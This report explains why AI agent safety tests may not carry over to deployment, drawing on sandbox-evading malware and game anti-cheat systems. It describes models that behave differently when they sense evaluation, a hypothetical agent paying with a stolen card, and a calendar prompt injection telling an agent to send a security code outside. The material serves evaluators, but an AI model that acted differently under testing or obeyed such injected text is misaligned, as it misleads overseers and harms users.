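Researchers say that a program has a split personality if it behaves differently in different environments. *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques* (Maffia, Nisi and colleagues, 2021) explains that malware mainly uses this strategy to show analysts harmless behaviour, or none at all. Malware can also stall, since a sandbox runs each program for a limited time. *Evasive Windows Malware* (Herzog, Viet Triem Tong and colleagues, 2020) uses the broader term "evasive malware", which also covers programs that look for antivirus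 software before they act.

The sandbox's record resembles the log of the gift card test. In both, the harmful act is missing, and the record doesn't explain why.

### Making the sandbox look real

Most sandboxes are virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. Like phone emulators, they are cheap to run in large numbers and easy to reset. But a virtual machine differs from an ordinary computer in ways that a program can detect. *A Measurement Study of AI-Environment Realism Gaps in Malware-Analysis Sandboxes* (Sui, Noureddine and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of sandboxes into generations, each with a new kind of difference and a new response from analysts. The fourth generation is the paper's own proposal, and the paper doesn't claim that malware already uses that kind of difference.

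| Generation | What reveals the sandbox | Response | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Signs of a virtual machine | Hide or change the signs | Once |
| Second | Timing and imperfect imitation of hardware | Use physical machines or better imitations | Once |
| Third | Few signs of past use | Make the machine look used | From time to time |
| Fourth | No traces of AI tools | Install AI tools and keep them current | Continuous |

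Analysts trying to disguise a virtual machine could hide only the signs they knew about. Herzog and colleagues cite a 2007 paper's prediction that virtual and real hardware would "remain dissimilar". *SandPrint* (2016) reports identifying 76 sandboxes and training a classifier that could reliably tell them apart from normal computers.

Malware can sometimes detect even an analysis system designed to be invisible to it. *BareCloud* (Kirat, Vigna and Kruegel, 2014) compared a physical machine with three analysis systems, including Ether, which was designed this way. It found 4,562 programs that made no lasting changes in Ether but made them on at least one of the other systems. The researchers examined these programs by hand and found that many had recognised the imitation hardware Ether relied on.

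A physical machine needs no imitation hardware, but analysts see less of what the program does. Kirat and colleagues put no recording software on the machine because a program could detect it. Instead, they compared the disk's contents before and after each run and captured network traffic from outside. This showed what the program had changed by the end, but not every step it took.

Restoring a machine after each run removes whatever the last program did, but also any evidence that a person uses the computer. Miramirkhani, Appini and colleagues (2017), in *Spotless Sandboxes*, tested whether the missing evidence was enough to reveal a sandbox. They collected signs of past use from 270 people's computers, sandboxes from 16 sources, and 22 fresh installations of Windows. Most of the signs were simple counts of things that build up through normal use, for example in a computer's files, system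 records and browsers.

A classifier using these signs distinguished users' computers from sandboxes with 92.86% accuracy. Out of 98 machines, it mistook five users' computers for sandboxes and two sandboxes for users' computers. Accuracy stayed above 90% even without the 20 most useful signs, so sandbox operators could not prevent detection by correcting only a few of them.

The signs also have to be consistent with each other. On average, the sandboxes had a higher reported age than users' computers but showed much less use. Miramirkhani and colleagues trained a model to estimate a computer's age from its signs of use, and the model's mean squared error was about six times as high for sandboxes as for users' computers.

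The classifier may score somewhat below 92.86% on a sandbox it has never encountered. Just over half of the sandbox observations came from one search engine's crawlers. The researchers split the observations at random, so the classifier probably trained on some of these crawlers and was tested on others.

Agent harnesses that start each session with an empty browser share this weakness.

Sui and colleagues studied a more recent difference. Many computers now have AI tools, such as coding assistants, that leave traces even when nobody is using them. They collected possible traces from 284 open-source AI projects and wrote small programs to look for them. In February 2026, they ran these programs on three computers with AI tools and on seven sandbox systems.

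Twelve traces appeared on the real computers but in none of the sandboxes. On average, 9.1% of 269 traditional sandbox checks gave a positive result on the real computers, compared with 1.9% to 7.6% in the sandboxes. These checks were slightly more likely to flag a real computer than a sandbox, partly because Windows 11 turns on some virtualisation features by default.

To confirm that the AI tools caused the difference, Sui and colleagues added AI software to a clean computer in 214 steps. The share of traces they found rose from 0.6% to 17.8%, while the result of the traditional checks stayed between 5.1% and 5.5%.

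The finding is also limited because the clean computer looked much like a sandbox before the installations. Malware that relied on these traces would therefore mistake many ordinary computers for sandboxes. The three reference computers all had the same powerful hardware, and the researchers do not present them as typical.

A sandbox operator would probably have to install real AI tools and keep updating them, because adding imitation traces would not be enough. When Sui and colleagues tried this, simple consistency checks exposed four of the five traces they tested, and the fifth was a genuine one left over from the earlier experiment.

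*Malware Dynamic Analysis Evasion Techniques*, a 2018 survey, had already concluded that new ways of recognising sandboxes readily defeat existing defences, including more realistic sandboxes. In the 2026 study, the sandboxes had become outdated because ordinary computers had changed. Similarly, if customers' devices and browsers change, an unaltered agent harness that resembled them last year may stand out today.

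### Running one program on different machines

Instead of relying on a single perfect sandbox, analysts can run a program in several environments and look for differences, as Kirat and colleagues did with a physical machine and three analysis systems. These systems worked in different ways, which was important because a program that recognises every sandbox in a comparison will hide its malicious behaviour in all of them, and the results will match.

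A difference doesn't prove that a program detected the analysis. Kirat and colleagues describe three other possible causes:

- The program may make random choices, such as picking a file name.
- One machine may lack software that the program needs.
- A server that the program contacts may respond differently from one run to the next.

To reduce these effects, they installed the same basic software on all four systems and started each program on all of them at the same time. They also controlled some network traffic so that identical requests for a server's address received identical replies. To allow for random choices, their comparison counted similar actions as partial matches. For example, two runs that each created a file would partly match even if the file names differed.

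For each of the three analysis systems, the researchers calculated a distance from 0 (the same behaviour as on the physical machine) to 1 (nothing in common). They squared the three distances, averaged the squares and took the square root to get a score. Distances of 1, 1 and 0.2 give a score of √((1 + 1 + 0.04) / 3), or about 0.82, compared with a simple average of 0.73. A program that behaves very differently in two systems therefore gets a high score even if it behaves almost normally in the third.

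The researchers first tested their method on 111 programs they had confirmed as evasive and 119 that were not. With a strict cut-off, it produced no false alarms but found only 40% of the evasive programs. They then applied it to 110,005 malware files collected over four months from July 2013, and it flagged 5,835 of them (5.3%). If it missed the same share as in the first test, and again produced no false alarms, the true number would be about 14,500. The researchers had no confirmed labels for the larger set, so they couldn't measure how many evasive files the method missed or how many it flagged wrongly.

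Of the flagged samples, 2,530 made lasting changes on the physical machine but on none of the other three systems. Analysts should therefore not treat a lack of activity in a sandbox as a sign that a program is harmless.

A program that does very little under analysis isn't necessarily evasive, either. In the study by Maffia and colleagues, up to 5% of the malware that started did very little, depending on the collection. The researchers couldn't tell whether these programs had detected the analysis by an unknown method, lacked software they needed, or failed to reach a server that no longer existed. A tester faces similar uncertainty when an agent finishes a run without either acting harmfully or refusing.

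The physical machine is not a perfect reference either. A program that waits longer than the test lasts will do nothing on any of the four systems, and a program that waits for a person to use the computer may also do nothing.

Even several physical machines in a laboratory are probably more alike than customers' computers. *When Malware Changed Its Mind* (Avllazagaj, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) avoided this problem by using records that an antivirus company collected in 2018 from 5.4 million real computers in 113 countries. The records covered 7.6 million runs of 2,424 malicious programs, 1,621 potentially unwanted ones and 22,443 harmless ones. Each program ran on at least ten computers.

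The researchers counted actions such as creating a file or changing a setting. Across different computers, the number of actions varied six times as much for malware as for harmless programs, and the number of files created varied 15 times as much. Runs weeks apart of the same program on the same computer varied much less. A tester who repeated a run on one machine could get consistent results and still miss most of the variation.

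Much of this variation may have causes other than evasion. For example, the Ramnit worm takes extra steps to gain control of a computer only when it runs without administrator rights on a vulnerable version of Windows. An analyst who studied it under those conditions might mistake the extra steps for its normal behaviour, even though the worm would skip them on many victims' computers.

The choice of statistic can hide unusual runs. In data from Avllazagaj and colleagues, a piracy tool called AutoPico created four files in most of its 62 recorded runs, two files in six runs, and between 17 and 20 files in four runs. The interquartile range covers only the middle half of the runs, so it is zero. The standard deviation is 3.67, mostly because of the four highest values. Ignoring rare runs makes sense when they come from crashes, but malware that attacks only certain targets may do harm only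 in rare runs. Avllazagaj and colleagues therefore also calculated wider ranges. Safety testers have a similar reason not to discard an agent's unusual runs as noise.

A few machines may still be enough for some purposes. On average, the file names that a malicious program used on three computers covered 90% of its runs, and using more than four computers added little. But file names are only one part of a program's behaviour. When the researchers grouped malware runs by similarity, about a third of the samples had runs in more than one group, which an analyst with a single run of each program would not have noticed.

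The records leave out programs that the antivirus software stopped early, so they may under-represent the most obviously harmful behaviour. The three-computer result comes from Windows malware and doesn't show how many environments an agent test needs.

### What one check reveals about intent

Before the study by Maffia and colleagues, estimates of how much malware checks whether it is being analyzed varied widely. A 2009 study found techniques aimed at the researchers' own sandbox in 0.03% of samples, while a 2012 study found checks for virtual machines in 81%. The studies measured different things, often in small collections of samples.

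Maffia and colleagues used a single tool to look for 53 known evasion techniques in malware. Malware often stops after its first successful check, which would hide any later ones. To keep the program running, the tool gave false answers to the 17 techniques that could have detected it or its virtual machine.

They ran it on 183,340 Windows programs:

- 100,000 malware samples, spread evenly over the years 2016 to 2020
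- 69,700 recent samples from 697 malware families
- 3,769 samples from groups that carry out targeted attacks
- 9,871 ordinary programs

Of the malware samples that started, 32.0% used at least one evasive technique in 2016, 29.8% in 2018 and 40.4% in 2020, compared with 8.4% of ordinary programs. The true shares could be higher, because the tool detected only techniques already documented.

These figures exclude four supposed signs of evasion, even though they were the most common techniques in the data. To find out what programs used such checks for, the researchers ran samples twice, changing the answer that the check received between runs. Programs behaved the same way both times in about 92% of cases involving these four techniques. They did so in only 4% of cases involving three checks for debuggers, the tools that analysts use to step through a program.

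Ordinary programs check the time and hardware for many reasons, such as estimating how long a task will take or dividing work among processors. Some programming tools add one of the four checks automatically, so a program's author may not know it is there.

A check is therefore weak evidence of intent. It is more informative to change the check's result and see whether the program behaves differently. The same applies to detection scripts on websites, many of which didn't lead to a block in the study by Gundelach and colleagues.

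One successful check doesn't guarantee how the rest of a run will go, either. Most evasive behaviour came early, but 11% of malware samples still used evasive techniques in the last tenth of their run.

Although evasion became more common overall, checks for virtual machines declined. The most common of these in 2016 and 2017 had dropped out of the top 20 techniques by 2020. Maffia and colleagues think this is probably because companies now run many of their servers on virtual machines, so malware that avoided them would miss valuable targets.

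Websites could come under similar pressure. If many customers use agents that run in the cloud, a shop that blocks all cloud browsers will lose sales. It might then rely less on the network address and more on other evidence, which would make testing from a cloud server less of a disadvantage. But fraud from cloud servers gives shops a reason to keep blocking them, so this may not happen.

### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

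Malware with a "split personality" detects that it is being analyzed and behaves differently. The closest equivalent in an AI model is evaluation awareness that changes how the model acts. In differential treatment, the software around the agent detects the test instead, and the agent may not know this.

The motives usually differ too. Malware authors want to mislead analysts, whereas most shops and banks block evaluators only by accident. Scam sites that show investigators a harmless page are much closer to malware, because their owners intend to deceive anyone who checks.

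An analyst who sees malware hide its harmful behavior in a sandbox learns something about the malware, whereas a tester whose agent is blocked by a shop learns something only about the shop. An agent that behaves differently in two environments may be responding to two different pages, so the difference alone is no reason to suspect it of hiding anything.

Malware analysts also have more control over their experiments than people who test AI agents. They can run exact copies of a malicious file on four machines at once and give each copy many of the same network replies. An agent may make different choices each time it receives the same task, and a live shop may change its stock or defences between runs. A single pair of runs is therefore weaker evidence about an agent than about a program, including when evaluators use it to judge whether a safety result will hold outside the test.

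Malware analysts try to make their sandboxes undetectable, but this is a poor model for testing agents on live services. The analyst owns the sandbox, and hiding it from malware harms nobody else. A tester who disguised a test harness from an online shop would be getting around defences that protect the shop and its customers.

Malware researchers can also study malware on real computers, an approach that may be more useful here. In a talk also titled *When Malware Changed Its Mind*, Dumitras (2023) argues that the security industry can learn from doing this ethically. Antivirus companies can do it because their software already runs on those computers. Similarly, a company that offers an AI agent may have records that could show how often websites block the agent in ordinary use. Outside testers don't usually have those records, so they may need the company's help to find out whether its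 customers meet the same blocks that appear in tests.

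## What do anti-cheat systems in games teach about silent and delayed responses?

Online games resemble agent testing more closely than malware analysis does. In malware analysis, the program under test checks for signs of an analyst. In an online game, the company running the environment decides whether a player's computer and play look honest, much as a shop decides whether a browser belongs to a customer. Some game companies have also explained publicly why they hide that judgement from the player.

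### What anti-cheat software checks

Players can alter the software on their own computers, so game companies look for cheating both there and on the companies' servers. *Anti-Cheat* (Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues, 2024) studies the anti-cheat software that runs on players' computers in 11 popular shooting games. This software identifies players by account and hardware, so that a banned cheater can't return just by opening a new account. It also checks the game's files and memory for changes, and looks for suspicious programs and tampering with the operating system.

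In seven of the 11 games, the anti-cheat software ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can inspect other programs. One of the seven, Valorant's Vanguard, also started when the computer did. In three of the other games, the anti-cheat software had only an ordinary program's access, and the last game had no separate anti-cheat software on the player's machine.

Collins and colleagues tried a set of attacks on each game and recorded whether the software blocked the attack, banned the account afterwards, crashed the game or missed the attack. *A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating* (Alangari and Alharbi, 2025) reports that only Valorant and Fortnite consistently stopped or detected most of the attacks. Cheats were on sale for all 11 games but tended to cost more where protection was stronger.

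An anti-cheat system's response can be hard to interpret. Some systems deliberately crash the game when they find a debugger, which could look like an ordinary fault. If researchers stop watching an account before a delayed ban arrives, they will record an attack as undetected even though the company had already noticed it.

The game server can gather its own evidence of cheating. It can recalculate the result of a player's action instead of trusting the player's computer, and it can search match records for inhuman precision or timing. A tester who inspected the player's computer would find no trace of this analysis.

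Longer records of play make cheat detection more reliable. In a study of Mario Kart Wii that Alangari and Alharbi review, the F1 score for detecting cheats was 0.77 on single frames and 0.91 on whole races. Earlier work detected bots in Quake with more than 95% accuracy, but it needed at least 200 seconds of movement. A server may therefore gather enough data to flag a player partway through a session, as a website could with an agent in the agent fingerprinting studies.

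### Why some games refuse virtual machines

Akros, which makes anti-cheat software, says it deliberately blocks virtual machines because they can isolate software from the host computer, which makes cheats harder to detect, and because some people use them to run several accounts. In a forum thread titled *Error*, a player who rents a PC in the cloud reports that the racing game F1 25 wouldn't start there. Another member replies that anti-cheat software inside a virtual machine can't verify whether it has scanned the whole computer.

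A tester who ran an agent on a similar cloud PC would probably get the same error, which would be easy to notice. The check can also reject ordinary computers. Vlad_Woland's *Unable to run in a Virtual Machine* describes a laptop on which Battlefield 6 stopped working after two Windows updates, although the owner had never installed a virtual machine. In *False Positive*, a player reports installing a virtual machine for academic work and being removed from a match while it wasn't running.

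These are individual complaints, and neither shows what triggered the check, but they fit Sui and colleagues' finding that sandbox checks can also flag ordinary computers.

### Why companies delay bans

Riot Games, which makes Valorant, often detects a cheater immediately but waits before banning the account. The company's *Vanguard x VALORANT* explains that an instant ban would let cheat makers test its defences. They could change the cheat, open a new account and see whether another ban followed. After a few rounds, they would know which check had caught them. A delay slows each round and makes it harder to connect a ban with its cause.

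Honest players keep meeting a cheater until the delayed ban arrives. In League of Legends, Riot Games has cut the number of games a cheater can play before a ban from more than 45 to fewer than ten, and it says most of the remaining delay is deliberate. Riot can also send different checks to players it considers riskier, so two people running the same game may face different scrutiny.

Valve, which makes Counter-Strike and Dota 2, used to describe a similar delay in its documentation for game developers. *Goals and methodology*, in a copy from July 2024, says that Valve Anti-Cheat (VAC) marked an account "for a delayed ban" and enforced the ban a few days later. One stated aim was to make it hard for cheaters to know whether Valve was detecting a particular cheat.

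By March 2026 that passage was missing from Valve's *Anti-Cheat Integration*, which instead covers bans that game developers issue themselves. VAC still exists, but the change leaves it unclear whether Valve still delays its bans. A newer system, VAC Live, responds more visibly. It cancels a Counter-Strike 2 match when it detects a cheater, according to *Valve Anti-Cheat* on the user-edited Valve Developer Community wiki.

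Activision, which publishes Call of Duty, bans accounts daily and often in large waves. Its *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Progress Report* (2022) says that it lets some cheaters keep playing, partly so that its staff can analyse their methods. Data from cheaters' machines also makes later ban waves more effective, according to the report.

But not every ban is slow. Activision said in March 2025 that it had removed 23% of cheaters before their first match.

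### Separate matches for suspects

Activision may also put suspected cheaters in a separate pool, where they play with each other while staff examine their accounts. *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat Update* (March 2025) explained that a large change in an account's behaviour or improbable results from a new account could trigger this. The company stressed that these players were not confirmed cheaters. Flagged accounts made up less than 0.15% of players in Black Ops 6 and Warzone, two Call of Duty games.

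A suspected cheater saw no error message and could keep playing, but against different people. If one member of a party (a group of friends who play together) had a flagged account, the whole party went into the pool. Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (September 2025) reported that more than 75% of the people in the pool were there because they had partied with a flagged player. For every flagged player, the pool therefore held more than three people whose own accounts had not been flagged.

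Activision began to notify flagged players and their parties. Until then, players had struggled to tell whether they were in the pool, and some wrongly assumed that the company suspected them.

In June 2026, Activision extended separate matchmaking to computers that fail device attestation. According to its *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2026), the owners receive a message, can use only one mode in each of two games, and can't play against people on consoles. Some computers fail because of faulty hardware or firmware, not tampering. On certain AMD systems with older firmware, the check fails even though the computer's own tools show the required security feature as enabled.

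### Decoys and altered games

Valve banned more than 40,000 Dota 2 accounts in February 2023 after using a decoy to identify cheaters. PC Gamer's *Valve lured 40,000 Dota cheaters into a trap* and Game Developer quote the company's explanation. Some cheats read information that the game stored on a player's computer but didn't display. After learning how these cheats worked, Valve released an update containing data that the game would never read in normal play. It later banned the accounts that had read this data, with "extremely high confidence" that each ban was deserved.

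The decoy had no effect on normal play, so cheaters had no obvious sign that they had been caught until they were banned. In Call of Duty, by contrast, some decoys appear only to particular players. Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat Progress Report* (2023) describes false characters that copy the movements of a real player in the match. Confirmed cheaters see them as opponents and waste time on them.

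Activision can also place a decoy character that only cheat software can reveal near a player it only suspects of cheating. If the player reacts to the decoy, that is evidence of cheating. An honest player sees nothing and may never learn about the test. Durst and Taylor (2023) argue in *Reversing Anti-Cheat's Detection-Generation Cycle With Configurable Hallucinations* that such decoys make cheat makers keep up with the game company, instead of the reverse. Cheat makers must learn to recognise a decoy, and the company can respond by changing how the decoy behaves.

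Activision has also changed the game itself for confirmed cheaters.

| Measure | What happens to the cheater | What an honest player may notice |
|---|---|---|
| Damage Shield | Shots do much less damage | Health falls unusually slowly |
| Cloaking | Honest players become invisible and silent | An opponent turns around in confusion |
| Disarm | Weapons disappear | An opponent has no weapon |
| Quicksand (withdrawn) | Movement slows or stops, and controls may change | An opponent moves strangely |

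Activision's Cloaking works somewhat like cloaking on the web, since what players see depends on whether the system has flagged them. But most of these measures are hardly silent. A cheater whose weapon vanishes will soon notice, and Activision says some have asked about it on social media. Activision withdrew Quicksand because the strange movements it caused could distract other players.

### False accusations

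Valve's secrecy also makes mistakes harder to investigate. Valve's *I've been VAC banned* says that the company never reveals which program triggered a ban, because this "would only benefit cheat developers". Valve accepts no appeals, although it removes bans it finds to be wrong. An honest player may therefore be unable to find out what caused a ban or prevent another.

Unusual software can trigger a ban. HotHardware's *Valve Counter Strike 2 Ban Wave Obliterates Seemingly Innocent Accounts* recalls that AMD's Anti-Lag+, a feature that came with a driver update, caused bans because it interfered with the game's code in a way that VAC treated as cheating. This contradicts Valve's assurance that updated graphics drivers will not cause a ban.

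PCGamesN's *Sizable VAC ban wave hits supposedly innocent CS2 players* covers another disputed wave, in January 2026. The banned players included a co-creator of a map Valve had just added to the game. When the article appeared, Valve hadn't said whether the bans were mistakes. According to CSDB's *What to Do If You Get VAC Banned in CS:GO*, the game's patch notes for December 2025 and January 2026 record small numbers of wrongful bans that Valve removed.

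These cases are difficult to turn into a rate of false accusations. Collins and colleagues tested the software with attacks, so their results can't show how often it accuses honest players. Alangari and Alharbi note that the precision and recall of FairFight, a commercial server-side system, are proprietary. In the Mario Kart study, the detector accused no honest player in one part of the data, but the researchers had first excluded anomalous recordings by the game's developers. Players with unusual styles or equipment are probably the most likely to be falsely accused, so a rate that excludes them may be too low.

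Anti-cheat software can also intrude on honest players' computers. Dorner and Klausner (2024), in *If It Looks Like a Rootkit and Deceives Like a Rootkit*, compared four kernel-level anti-cheat systems with rootkits, programs that embed themselves deep in an operating system and usually hide there. They found that two, Vanguard and FACEIT Anti-Cheat, clearly behaved like rootkits. Server-side analysis intrudes much less, but players are less likely to notice that the company is watching them.

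### Silent and delayed responses in agent tests

The game companies' statements show that a normal-looking session is weak evidence that a system has not recognised a visitor. An agent's harness may get through a shop's checkout without an error page even though the shop has already flagged its account. A delayed penalty can distort the next test instead of the current one.

Suppose a tester gives the gift card task to one agent on Monday, using 50 new accounts, and the agent pays with the stolen card in 10 of the 50 runs. The shops recognise the harness but do nothing until Thursday, when they restrict all 50 accounts. The following Monday the tester reuses the accounts for a second agent. This agent behaves exactly like the first but can't complete a payment. The tester would report harm rates of 20% and 0%, and testing the agents in the opposite order would have reversed them.

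A short test can also overstate lasting harm. If the shops cancelled the 10 payments on Thursday, the cardholder might lose nothing, but a log that ended on Monday would show 10 completed frauds. The tester could still conclude that the agent was willing to pay with someone else's card.

Some delays may depend on use rather than time. If a service acts only after several suspicious sessions, a tester who uses each account once may never see its response, while a customer who sends an agent there every day might see it within a week. The service could also flag test accounts because they share a device or network address with a suspicious one, much as a game moves a flagged player's whole party into the separate pool.

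Decoys could wrongly flag well-meaning AI agents. Valve could be confident in its Dota 2 bans because honest players' software had no reason to read the data hidden as a decoy. A website could similarly hide a link from human visitors, but an agent that reads the page's code might follow it in good faith. The site could then treat the agent as hostile without telling it.

These effects on agent tests are inferred from games, not observed in AI agents. The statements from Valve, Riot and Activision concern cheating in games, and none describes a delayed ban or a decoy for an AI agent. Rocket League (2026) announced anti-cheat software that targets bots as well as cheats, but its response is visible because it cancels the match. Akamai and DataDome do sell tools that let websites respond quietly to automated visitors, but their manuals don't show how often site owners use them on AI agents.

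Shops have some of the same reasons to hide a response. People who test stolen card numbers in bulk learn something from an instant refusal, just as cheat makers learn from an instant ban. But letting a cheater play a few more matches does a game company fairly little harm, while a shop that delays acting on a fraudulent order may send out the goods first. Delayed penalties therefore seem more likely for scraping, fake reviews and bulk account creation than for payments.

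## How can an evaluator tell that a safety result will not carry over to deployment?

An ordinary-looking log can't show whether a shop has flagged an account, altered a page or postponed its response. An evaluator who wants to know whether a result will carry over needs other evidence. Suppose the gift card test produced no fraud in 200 runs. Before reporting this as a sign of safety, the evaluator can take five steps:

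1. List how the test differs from deployment.
2. Confirm that each run reached the risky step.
3. Run a harmless control task through the same path.
4. Run the same tasks in the harness and in a setting like deployment, and compare them pair by pair.
5. State where the result applies.

The steps that take the least work come first, so an evaluator can find out that few runs reached the checkout before comparing the test with customers' conditions.

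### List the differences

For the gift card test, the list might look like this.

| | In the test | For a customer | What might change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Rented cloud server | Own laptop or phone | Browser traits and device checks |
| Network | Data-centre address | Home address | Whether the shop blocks the connection |
| Account | New, with no purchases | Years of orders | Fraud score and payment limits |
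| Identity | The tester's own harness | A named product | Access that shops give to some products |
| Defences | The shop's checks on the day of the test | The shop's current checks, the customer's bank and the product's own safeguards | Which harmful acts go through |

An outside tester may not know whether the model supplier's own defences are active. A test of election information in October 2026 led to a dispute about this. It involved chatbots answering questions, not agents acting on websites, but the problem is the same. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) summarises the study, which Gardner's nonprofit commissioned. Researchers put common voter questions to seven AI services. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. The rate was about one in three for Claude,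 one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

A nonprofit ran part of its test through Anthropic's developer interface, which lets programs send requests directly to a model. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026), Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive for this reason. The nonprofit said it had found comparable results on the web interface. They could both be right, since a missing safeguard may make little difference to questions about voting dates. The most convincing way to find out whether the interface mattered would be to ask the same questions on both interfaces on the same day and count how many answers change.

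Anthropic's *election safeguards update* gives much better figures for two Claude models, which responded appropriately to 100% and 99.8% of 600 election prompts. But that test measured whether Claude declined harmful requests and helped with legitimate ones, so a model could pass it and still give a voter the wrong deadline.

In 2024 the interface did make a difference for two other companies. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* describes a test that journalists ran through developer interfaces. A Meta spokesman called the analysis "meaningless" because the public uses a different product. The journalists then repeated a few questions on the consumer chatbots. According to *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*, also from Proof News, Meta AI and Google's Gemini consistently gave stock answers there. These were not very informative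 but, unlike the earlier answers, they were not inaccurate. This is fairly weak evidence, because the journalists had already shown the companies those questions.

"Meaningless" was also too strong, because other companies build their own products on developer interfaces, and their customers may get the answers that the journalists got. A result can carry over to one deployment and not to another, so the evaluator has to state which deployment the list of differences is for.

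### Confirm that each run reached the risky step

Under the statistical "rule of three", if something never happens in *n* independent runs, the upper limit on its true rate, with 95% confidence, is about 3 / *n*. If an evaluator finds no fraud in 200 such runs, the fraud rate could therefore still be as high as about 1.5%.

An agent that commits fraud at a rate *p* has probability 1 − *p* of completing one run without fraud, and probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ of completing *n* runs without fraud. The rule's upper limit is the value of *p* at which this second probability falls to 5%. At any higher rate, a clean record would have less than a 5% chance. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3 / *n* when *n* is large.

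For 200 runs, the limit is 3 / 200, or 1.5%. But if only 50 of those runs reached the checkout, as in the earlier example, only those 50 show what the agent does there, so the limit is 3 / 50, or 6%. To bring it down to 1%, the evaluator would need about 300 runs that reach the checkout. If 25% of runs reach it, that takes about 1,200 runs in total.

The 1.5% is still a correct limit on how often a run in this harness ends in fraud. It would also apply to customers' runs if shops blocked their agents as often as they blocked the agent in this harness.

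The evaluator can't count early refusals as equivalent to the 50 checkouts. Suppose the agent refused at the start in 30 of the 200 runs and went ahead in the other 85%. The limit on fraud without blocks is then 85% × 6%, or about 5%. Treating the 30 refusals and the 50 checkouts as 80 equivalent runs would give a limit of 3 / 80, or 3.75%, which is too low because the shops' blocks removed only runs in which the agent hadn't refused.

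The rule also holds only if the runs are independent. If the 50 runs were ten repeats at each of five shops, and the repeats at each shop always had the same result, the evaluator would effectively have five observations. The exact formula would give a limit of about 45%.

In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) used AgentDojo to test Progent, a defence that checks an agent's tool calls against a set of rules. Their agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. On office tasks such as reading a calendar, no attack succeeded whether the defence was on or off. The defence therefore couldn't be the reason the attacks failed, and the researchers wanted to rule out a broken pipeline.

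The researchers examined the record of a typical task, in which the user asked for a summary of the day's appointments. An attacker had hidden an instruction in a calendar entry telling the agent to send a security code to an outside address. The calendar tool returned this instruction to the model along with the entry, but the agent ignored it and answered the user's question. When the researchers directly asked the agent to carry out the six attack goals, it could achieve three.

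They concluded that the zero was real and that the model tended not to be diverted when the user only asked it to read something. When the user asked it to act, attacks on the undefended agent succeeded 19% of the time on banking tasks and 58% of the time on messaging tasks.

This is a good check, but the evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. One record shows that an attack could reach the model, but doesn't establish that every attack did. The agent also may have been unable to achieve half of the six goals. If so, only 24 of the 48 combinations of eight user tasks and six goals had a goal it could achieve, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 12%, not 6%. The true limit is probably higher because the cases share tasks and goals.

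An uninformative zero can also distort an average. Narisetty and colleagues say that their security comparison relies on the banking and messaging tasks, but they include the office tasks in their mean attack rate of 25.8% for the undefended agent. Without the office tasks, the mean would be about 39%.

### Run a harmless control task

The evaluator can next ask the agent to buy the same gift card from the same shop in the same harness, but with a payment card it has permission to use. If the shop blocks this purchase too, the harness is probably the cause, and the absence of fraud reveals very little about the agent.

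The control has to follow the risky task as far as the risky step, in this case the checkout, and should use the same item, price and account age. If the "stolen" card in the risky task is really a second card belonging to the tester, the shop will see two almost identical purchases, and only the agent's instructions will differ. But neither purchase will trigger the checks that a card reported as stolen would.

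If a control purchase succeeds, the shop is not blocking all of the agent's purchases. If the agent still commits no fraud, the evaluator can check the log for a refusal. If there isn't one, the agent may have made a mistake, or the shop may have reacted to something else in the run.

An evaluator needs separate controls for the agent's access and its ability. Narisetty and colleagues used direct requests to test whether the agent could achieve the attacker's goal, because a permitted purchase may not show that it can.

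Repeating the control during the test also helps. If the control succeeds on Monday but fails on Thursday, the shop may have restricted the account or changed its defences, and the evaluator knows which runs to question.

The grader needs a control too. An evaluator can give it a log that contains a known fraud and check whether it flags the fraud. If it doesn't, a result of zero frauds could mean that the grader missed them.

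### Compare matched runs

The first three steps can reveal a faulty test, but they can't show how the agent behaves in deployment. To find that out, the evaluator has to run the same tasks in a second setting, such as the released product on an ordinary home computer, signed in to an account with a purchase history. Malware analysts do something similar when they compare how one program behaves on several machines.

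Suppose the evaluator runs 100 tasks once in each setting and gets these results.

| | Harm in the deployment-like setting | No harm there |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in the harness | 4 | 2 |
| No harm in the harness | 12 | 82 |

The harm rate is (4 + 2) / 100, or 6%, in the harness and (4 + 12) / 100, or 16%, in the deployment-like setting. Some of this gap could be due to chance.

McNemar's test estimates how likely such a gap would be by chance, using only the 14 tasks whose results differed. If the setting made no difference, each of these tasks would be equally likely to show harm in either setting, like a coin toss. The test therefore calculates the probability that 14 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 2 to 12.

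There are 2¹⁴, or 16,384, possible sequences of 14 tosses. One has no heads, 14 have one and 91 have two, which makes 106. Including equally uneven splits in the other direction doubles this to 212, and 212 / 16,384 is about 0.013. This is the exact McNemar *p*-value, the probability of a split at least this uneven if the setting made no difference. The evaluator has fairly good evidence that the harness result understates the harm, but the size of the gap is uncertain, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of 3 to 17 percentage points.

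The test doesn't explain the gap, so the evaluator can check how far the agent got in the harness on the 12 tasks that showed harm only in the deployment-like setting. If shops had blocked it on ten of those tasks, differential treatment would be the obvious explanation. If it had reached the checkout on all 12 and refused, the evaluator might look at whether the model suspected it was being tested.

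A high *p*-value doesn't prove that a result carries over. If only five tasks had different results, and all five showed harm only in the deployment-like setting, the *p*-value would still be 2 / 32, or about 0.06. With so few differences, the test can't reach the usual threshold of 0.05. Equal harm rates can also hide differences between the settings. If seven tasks showed harm only in the harness and seven only in the deployment-like setting, the rates would match even though 14 tasks had different outcomes.

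Pairing works only if the setting is the main difference between the two runs, so the evaluator should run both versions of a task at about the same time. Varying which setting goes first also helps, in case the first run affects the second.

### A simulator, a camera and 240 trials

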